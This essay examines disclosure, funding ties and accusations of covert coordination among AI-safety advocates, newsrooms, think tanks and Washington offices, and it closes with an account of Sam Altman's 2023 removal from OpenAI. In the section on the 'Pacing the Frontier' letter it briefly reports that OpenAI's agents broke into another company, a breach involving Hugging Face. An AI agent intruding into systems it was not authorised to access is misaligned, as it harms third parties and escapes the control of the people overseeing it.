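That small donation caused the most trouble. In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that one of the groups in the story had helped to fund the reporter, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, found it "telling" that OpenAI attacked the funding instead of answering the findings.

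Crosson and OpenAI both had a point. Even if the story was entirely accurate, readers deserved to know that one of its subjects was a donor. NBC should have told them when it published the story, without waiting for the company under scrutiny to complain.

The broader accusation is that donors are buying alarming coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But many reporters who cover AI often write about these topics, and the review did not compare the fellows with colleagues on ordinary salaries. Some of its examples, such as stories about deepfakes and data centres' energy use, are standard technology news. The review also found a few favourable stories, and Tani noted that fellows had written critically about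 Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and that the host newsrooms control assignments. People at several of those newsrooms told Tani the same. A firewall can stop a donor from dictating a story, but the donor still influences which stories exist. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow. When a newsroom is cutting jobs, a free AI reporter lets it publish more AI coverage than its editors would otherwise have paid for. The extra coverage is an effect of the donor's money, though it may well be good for readers, since AI companies are powerful and need scrutiny.

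Outlets handle the disclosure differently. NBC's note covered only one donor that appeared in one story. Transformer, a Tarbell project, has a permanent statement in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient is its main funder. This covers the donor with the broadest interests, but someone who follows a link to a single article may never see it. A sentence in each fellow's AI stories naming Tarbell, its largest donor, and any donor mentioned in the story would fix both problems.

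Tarbell now also funds well-known journalists. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would make grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects until the end of 2027. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. NPR is to receive a separate $250,000. Listeners who have trusted these presenters for years have less reason to look up who is paying for the show, so a spoken disclosure matters more on this show than it would on an unknown reporter's.

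### Guilt by association

People who disclose their ties give hostile readers material for attacks. eNCA notes that the Daily Caller, a conservative website, called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Crozier (2026) puts "independent" in scare quotes in its headline, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A shared funder is a fair reason to ask questions about a group, but it doesn't show that Anthropic directs the group's work.

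Denying an affiliation doesn't help much either. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes the company's newly rich employees as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight", or people at least curious about the movement. An employee who denies belonging to it can still be described this way, because someone in hiding would also deny it.

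American law has long recognised that naming an organisation's members can expose them to harm. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced violence. AI safety advocates face nothing comparable, and the president of a trillion-dollar company needs less protection than those members did. But a junior policy analyst who once attended an effective altruism conference has a fair claim to privacy.

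Money, jobs and close family ties are better subjects for a disclosure rule than membership in a movement, because they create a definite interest in a decision and others can check them. "Effective altruist" is a vague term that covers people who work at Anthropic and people who want to shut it down. A legislator learns more from an analyst who says, "My salary comes from Coefficient, and I think AI development should slow down," than from one who says, "I am an effective altruist."

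Open Philanthropy's renaming in November 2025 shows how hard it is to separate disclosure from public relations. The foundation said its new name, Coefficient Giving, reflected its growing work with other donors. Tani discussed the change alongside the foundation's unhappiness with a series of critical articles in Politico and its hiring of experienced political communications staff. Critics could easily see the new name as an attempt to escape a bad reputation.

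Both motives may have played a part. Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage", but he also volunteered that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. The new name doesn't conceal the foundation's record, because people can still connect the two. Coefficient's grant history is still public, and Transformer's funding statement gives both names. Dropping the word "Open" mattered less for transparency than the foundation's decision eight years earlier to stop publishing personal relationships.

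### Who checks

| What people disclose | Why they disclose it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying clients and spending | Federal law | House and Senate officials; government auditors sample the filings each year |
| Executive-branch officials' financial interests | Federal law | Agency ethics officers, and prosecutors in serious cases |
| Outside pay for people working in the Senate | Senate rules | The Senate's ethics committee |
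| Control of a listed company and its dealings with executives' families | Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who can sue |
| A foundation's grants | Tax law for private foundations; choice for searchable databases | The tax authority, journalists, and outside databases such as Manifund's |
| Grant officers' personal relationships | The foundation's own policy | Decision-makers inside the foundation |
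| Donors behind a news story | The outlet's or funder's own policy | Editors, and sometimes the people in the story |

Lobbying reports, officials' financial reports and lists of grants are routine, but even these can be slow to appear. When the Washington Examiner looked for the Future of Life Institute's donation to Tarbell in autumn 2025, the institute's latest available tax filing only ran to the end of 2023.

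Opponents do much of the checking where the law doesn't require disclosure. OpenAI noticed the donor that NBC had failed to mention, and conservative reporters have traced AI safety funding more persistently than most of the movement's allies have. Opponents are useful because they have a reason to search hard, but they look mainly for facts that embarrass the other side, and they can't see a foundation's internal files. Coefficient could let an outside auditor read its confidential relationship disclosures and publish each year how many grants involved a close personal tie and in how many of those the person with the tie helped make the decision.

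## Accusations of covert coordination in Washington

Opponents who trace AI safety funding often claim that foundations, think tanks and AI companies are secretly working together to control American AI policy. Some of these groups do work together, just as trade associations, unions and environmental groups agree on a message and divide up meetings. The rule is that advocates may coordinate but not covertly, which means they must not hide from the public or from decision-makers that they are acting together or who pays.

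Suppose six residents write to their council to oppose a car park. If each disliked the plan and wrote independently, they did not coordinate. If they met and signed one letter, they coordinated openly. But if they met and agreed to send six letters, each written as if its author did not know the other five, they deceived the council about how many people had reached that view independently.

Someone who alleges covert coordination has to show both that the accused agreed to act together and that they tried to hide it, and a shared funder doesn't prove either.

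### Horizon's fellows

The accusations became prominent on 13 October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technical fellows in government. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. A year later, by Politico's count, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

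Several Horizon fellows worked for the people writing AI rules. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

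Politico took many of these names from Horizon's own website, so the placements were not secret. But Mike Levine, a spokesman for Horizon's funder, Open Philanthropy, would not disclose how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, did not answer when Politico asked how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

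Both organisations said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, so it is weak evidence that the programme screened for belief. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about catastrophic risks, which suggests that the programme began with a clearer purpose than Horizon later advertised.

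Two ethics experts objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, funding foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that appeared to be independent.

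Levine gave an innocent explanation: Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. Even then, he said, the foundation had no active role in choosing, training or placing them. This is plausible, and a fellowship has good reasons to keep its funder at a distance. But whatever the founders intended, a Senate aide still can't tell from the name "Horizon" that Open Philanthropy funds the fellowship. Fellows could solve this by naming Horizon's largest donor when they introduce themselves.

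Stretton also said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That is true only if Open Philanthropy counts as part of the industry. The foundation did have close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, though he promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

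It is harder to show that the fellows served the companies' interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Levine replied that it would burden those companies most and leave smaller developers alone. Altman had asked Congress for licences, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed them that June because they looked "like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it less likely that the fellows were promoting licences on behalf of Anthropic.

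Other journalists repeated the findings in stronger terms. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Politico had called Horizon "little-known", which is a much weaker claim, since an organisation that hides nothing can be little known if few people have looked at its website.

### RAND's licensing draft and the executive order

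The best evidence of secrecy in Politico's article concerned the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the American government. In April 2023, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not final.

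A proposal that has reached about 40 congressional staffers can already influence a bill. The staffers presumably knew who had given it to them, but companies, civil rights groups and other researchers could not respond to a text they had never seen. People often circulate drafts in confidence, and a reader might have mistaken this one for RAND's official position, but Alstott could have published it with "draft" and "not a RAND report" at the top.

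The email doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was directing him. The foundation gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk that same month, but RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, and Politico reported no instruction from the foundation.

When speakers share a funder, an audience that doesn't know this can be misled, even if the funder gave them no instructions. In September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of the centre's funding, including $55 million to launch it. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he heard had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

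Suppose a senator thinks a bill is as likely to be good as bad, and that each adviser is four times as likely to recommend a good bill as a bad one. If a fellow and two witnesses all recommend it independently, the odds that it is good rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If all three got their opinion from the same source, their recommendations count as one, and the odds are only 4 to 1. The real advisers were somewhere in between, since they did their own research and some of Murdick's colleagues emphasised quite different risks. But a senator who doesn't know they had a common funder can't allow for it.

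RAND's influence on the White House was more direct. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and its fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for that section. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony.

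A RAND spokesperson said the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements could be true if Matheny's staff did the drafting. An AI researcher whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico's report thought RAND had become an "influence operation" by suggesting key provisions itself instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities.

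RAND influenced the order, but the White House knew whose drafts it was using, so the influence was not hidden from it. Alstott had also made the same recommendations in public testimony. But the public did not know how much of the order came from RAND until reporters found out. The White House could have fixed this by publishing a list of outside contributors with the order.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and to name any staff paid by other organisations. These questions were reasonable, but the letter was unreliable. Cruz treated the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had left the trust nine months earlier to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

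The grants were public. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. This and the April grant make up the $16 million that Cruz cited. After the controversy, Open Philanthropy (2024) announced another $2.5 million for RAND, partly for a programme to train people in technology policy.

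Congress also questioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, senior members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST on 14 December 2023, when it was planning a research partnership with RAND. They complained that the agency had not announced a competition for research grants connected to the institute, and said that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy".

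NIST said it would respond through the appropriate channels, and five days after the letter it asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models. WIRED, in a story reposted by AIPressRoom, could not establish whether the letter had prompted the request. The lawmakers were right to press the agency, because NIST was responsible for running a fair competition whoever won it. Their committee had hosted a Horizon fellow that autumn, but its leaders were evidently still willing to challenge a think tank that shared Horizon's funder.

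### Accusations from the Trump administration

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the accusations shifted to Anthropic. That October, Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X to an essay about the dangers of AI that Clark had published under his own name. Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A company that argues publicly for regulation may well be acting in its own interest, but it isn't hiding what it wants.

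The following month, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to Horizon. It found that one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls and that another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Many effective altruists want such controls to keep advanced chips from China. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. A third fellow had worked for Jim Banks, a Republican senator who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips.

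The two accounts of work on export controls came from profiles Horizon itself had published. The claim that the third fellow shaped Banks's bill is an inference, and Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked. Many Republicans who worry about China's army want the same controls, so Banks didn't need an effective altruist to interest him in the subject. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Congress left the chip provision out of the final defence bill that December.

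In September 2026 the administration attacked the movement's beliefs more than its conduct. Scribner reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to Nolan and Forlini. None of these statements identifies a hidden agreement. Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" comes closer because it implies an organised network, but he was describing groups that openly campaign for tougher rules.

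Nolan and Forlini interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. When a fear is this common, two people expressing it in the same week is poor evidence of coordination.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The administration was reacting partly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

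A week later, Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the public had misunderstood the story. He described Coxon as a longstanding believer in AI doom who had joined the companies to change them from within, then resigned at a well-chosen moment with help from an organised movement. He pointed to a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in political technology that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. He also cited a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

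The scholarship figure came from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. Goertzel admitted the figure was "online gossip" because the detailed records no longer seemed to be public. His other evidence was that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, had long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from inside. He thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt.

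If the biographical details are right, they correct the popular story of an ordinary programmer who became alarmed by what he saw at work, but they don't show that anyone else planned his announcement. 80,000 Hours publishes its advice for anyone to read, and a person who follows it isn't necessarily under orders. By Goertzel's own account, Coxon also left two months before his shares vested, so if this was a publicity stunt, it cost him a substantial amount of money. He then told TIME that he hoped to go into public communication about AI, which a secret campaigner would probably not disclose.

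Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on the field, gave a different explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He argued that similar warnings had gone largely unnoticed for years. By September 2026, the Hugging Face breach and AI's results in mathematics had made the wider public more receptive. In his view, Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come".

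Lambert can't know what Coxon was thinking any better than Goertzel can, but Lambert's account explains more. A movement able to attract 100 million readers whenever it liked probably wouldn't have waited until 2026. Still, if Coxon did receive the scholarship, he could have made the accusation less damaging by mentioning it in his posts, so that readers knew where his views came from.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

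More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already jointly published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter acknowledged organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

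The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, portrayed the letter as part of a premeditated campaign. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) traced the connections of its organisers, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, who lead Guidelight. Hedley had used the effective altruists' online forum since 2015 and spoken at one of their conferences. He had also been a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Adler had donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

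Some of these connections are real and relevant. A reader deciding how much weight to give the letter may well want to know that Hedley has been close to effective altruism for a decade. Others are very weak. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, more than a year after the FTX fund collapsed. Adler gave to a cause that Anthropic also supports, but that doesn't mean he consulted Anthropic.

Wang also found it suspicious that Congress reacted so quickly. Two days after the breach became public, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a way of shutting down AI systems, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of a bill on frontier AI. Anthropic ranked second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among Obernolte's. But the database behind those rankings combines donations from a company's employees and its political committee, so the rankings don't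 show how much the company itself chose to give.

A more ordinary explanation for the speed is that campaigners and legislators keep proposals ready and wait for an event that will make people pay attention. They had prepared in that sense, but they didn't need to know that OpenAI's agents were about to break into another company. Evidence of a secret plan would be something like a message from before 21 July assigning roles to Guidelight, Anthropic and the two congressmen. Wang relies instead on job histories, donation records and the organisations' websites, which nearly anyone could have looked up.

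### The bill that Anthropic kept confidential

Anthropic was less open than the employees who signed the letter. In 2026 it circulated a confidential AI bill in Congress, and Politico obtained the bill and published it on 16 October. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required organisations that evaluate AI models to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI.

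Companies often write bills and give them to congressional staff in private. Federal law requires Anthropic to report its lobbying spending but not to publish its drafts. The staff knew Anthropic had written this draft, so it wasn't deceiving them about the source. The draft was kept from the public, the states whose laws were at risk, and safety groups that might have expected Anthropic to be on their side.

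The leak showed that confidentiality had kept out useful criticism. Once critics could read the section on state laws, Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the draft had stayed private until a member of Congress introduced it, the same critics would have had to persuade a sponsor already committed to the text. *Pacing the Frontier* was open to public criticism from the day it appeared, and Anthropic could have opened its bill to criticism as early by posting it online when it first went to congressional staff.

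The backlash is also evidence against the view that Anthropic and the safety groups form a single, centrally directed network, as Sacks and Wang both portray them. Safety groups that took direction from Anthropic would not have publicly attacked its bill and forced the company to retreat.

### Corporate fellows and Sacks's investments

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other programmes besides Horizon's paid for congressional staff, including the one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through AAAS. These companies would have to obey any AI law that Congress passed, so by Stretton's standard their conflict of interest was plainer than Open Philanthropy's. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer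 scientist who co-wrote a White House document on AI and civil rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as the former Google executive Eric Schmidt.

He meant this as a criticism of both, and a common practice can still be a bad one. Congress relies on outsiders because it employs few technical experts of its own. Zwetsloot said offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so company lobbyists could not overpower them, and he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Until then, whoever can afford to pay fellows will have more influence over the advice Congress hears. Raji complained that groups focused on bias, privacy and civil rights could not match the money and organisation behind those focused on catastrophe.

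Sacks had his own conflicts of interest while he was accusing others. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him two ethics waivers allowing him to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy despite his remaining interests. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets. The Times reported that his public filings omitted the value of his remaining holdings and the dates of his sales. Sacks rejected the article's account, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules.

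Readers of Sacks's published waiver could learn that he had a conflict of interest but not how much money he stood to make, which shows that a published waiver can fall well short of full disclosure. His accusations could still be true despite his investments.

### Secrecy, shared views and shared money

Advocates and their allies did keep some things from the public. The cases differ in what decision-makers knew and what everyone else could find out.

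| Case | What decision-makers knew | What outsiders could not easily learn |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon's fellows, 2023 | Who the fellows were and that Horizon had placed them | How much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy |
| Alstott's licensing proposal, 2023 | Who had given it to them | The text and its author |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Which drafts came from RAND | How much RAND had written |
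| Anthropic's bill, 2026 | That Anthropic had written it | The text, until Politico published it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The request, the signatories and the organisers | Who funded the organisers, without looking them up |

In each case, officials knew whom they were dealing with, so it is hard to support the worst version of the accusation, that advocates deceived the government about who was advising it. But officials did not necessarily know who funded their advisers, and the public often could not see proposals while they were still easy to change. Alstott's email and Anthropic's bill are the clearest examples, because someone deliberately kept a text private. The evidence against Coxon and the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* is mostly about their friends, former employers and funders, and it would look much the same if they had agreed with one another without coordinating.

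Secret coordination may still have happened, since people who hide an agreement well leave little for reporters to find. But that is true of every group in Washington, and the critics have had three years, a leaked email, a leaked bill and a friendly administration to help them find evidence. Treating missing evidence as support for the accusation would make it impossible to test.

Some practices changed after 2023. Matheny stepped down from Anthropic's trust within two months of Politico's first article. In early 2024, two safety nonprofits began lobbying Congress directly, which brought their spending under federal reporting rules. By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too, according to the Washington Examiner. Horizon also said it had many donors, although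 Good Ventures alone gave it $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

Stretton's main proposal, that fellows avoid issues their funders care about, was not adopted. Horizon still says that the host office decides what each fellow works on. His rule would be hard to apply anyway, because Congress takes AI fellows to work on AI. It would be more practical for each office to publish its fellows' names, their funders and the bills they worked on. The Washington Examiner could then have checked whether Banks's fellow worked on his chip bill.

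## Fair procedure and the removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Two of the four had longstanding ties to effective altruism, and their board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Four days later, Altman had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board.

The directors who removed Altman made the decision themselves, whereas critics accuse advocates in Washington of steering other people's decisions. Few people dispute that the directors were entitled to remove him, but they gathered their evidence in secret and gave him no chance to answer it before they voted. They say they had no choice, because he would have blocked them if he had known.

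### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was president and chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

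A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could overrule the directors. One of a nonprofit board's main jobs is to choose and assess the chief executive, and it may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified to this in May 2026. He was appearing for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and charged $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). However, few lawyers would dispute this point.

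Dismissing Altman took four votes, a majority of the six-member board. Altman and Brockman were likely to oppose it, so the other four all had to agree, and one change of mind would have left the board split three to three. Sutskever later said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam". That happened in 2023, after several directors left in quick succession and the board did not replace them. The board kept its full authority despite the vacancies, but they made the majority fragile, because new directors might have sided with Altman.

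When Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. All three men confirmed the agreement, though Brockman called it informal. The board was alarmed when it found out, because two employees appeared to have a power over the chief executive that belonged to the directors.

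The law is less clear on whether the board could act without warning than on whether a majority was enough. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014) the Delaware Supreme Court heard the case of a chief executive whose fellow directors had dismissed him without warning at a regular board meeting. The court said directors need no advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss, though it disapproved of deceiving them. Special meetings, however, normally require notice to every director. Brockman said the other directors had met without him, so he might have had grounds to challenge their decisions. Neither he nor Altman went to court, and they had no reason to once they returned to OpenAI days later.

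### Sutskever's memo

Most of what outsiders know about the case against Altman comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever in a deposition on 1 October 2025, which later became public.

Sutskever had been sharing his worries with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned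 of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (quoted in Marketing AI Institute, *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*). He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

The memos contained no single decisive act. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described a "small accumulation of detailed patterns of behavior". Some of the stories he and Farrow heard from Altman's colleagues were trivial. In one, Altman claimed to have been a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking.

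A case built from many small incidents is only as reliable as its source if one person reported them all. The same number of reports from different people would be strong evidence of a habit. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer took him through several allegations and asked whom he had checked them with.

| Allegation in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it |
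|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, recounting a talk with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for a model, GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | The colleague, Jason Kwon |
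| Altman had subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Partly Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended some of their meetings |

Sutskever had not spoken to any of the people in the last column about these allegations. He said that it had not occurred to him to do so and that he had fully believed Murati. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said he had learned from the experience "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". The memo suggested that the directors talk to other people, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but Sutskever did not know whether they had.

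The directors may have spoken to people without his knowledge, and they also had evidence of their own. McCauley testified that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised concerns, that Altman resisted oversight, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The New Yorker reported that as McCauley left a meeting, an employee asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it in the many hours he had just spent briefing the board.

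Murati stood by her complaints in recorded testimony for the trial. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her sworn testimony makes the memo more credible, but she is still the only source for some of the incidents.

Sutskever thought the board had rushed, and blamed its inexperience "in board matters". He testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That work did not amount to an inquiry, because he did it privately and nobody with a different view of the facts could correct the case while he was assembling it.

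### From Friday to Tuesday

Sutskever told Altman of his dismissal on a video call on Friday 17 November. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. They wanted him to stay at the company, but he resigned that day. They named Murati interim chief executive. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had hindered its work, but gave no examples.

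Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told the New Yorker that he stopped for cocktails each evening, but that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The closest Altman came to a hearing was a tense call with the board, after it had decided to remove him. According to people on the call, he responded to the accusation of habitual deception by saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying this.

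OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her argument is more defensible than it sounds, because the nonprofit's stated purpose was to benefit humanity and a company can become an obstacle to that. But it was a poor way to reassure people whose jobs were at stake, and Sutskever thought that destroying the company in November 2023 would "definitely" not have been consistent with the mission. A lawyer for the company warned the directors that they might be breaching their legal duties if it collapsed. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner regarded this warning as an attempt to intimidate her.

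On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He later testified that he had changed sides to save the company from destruction. On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

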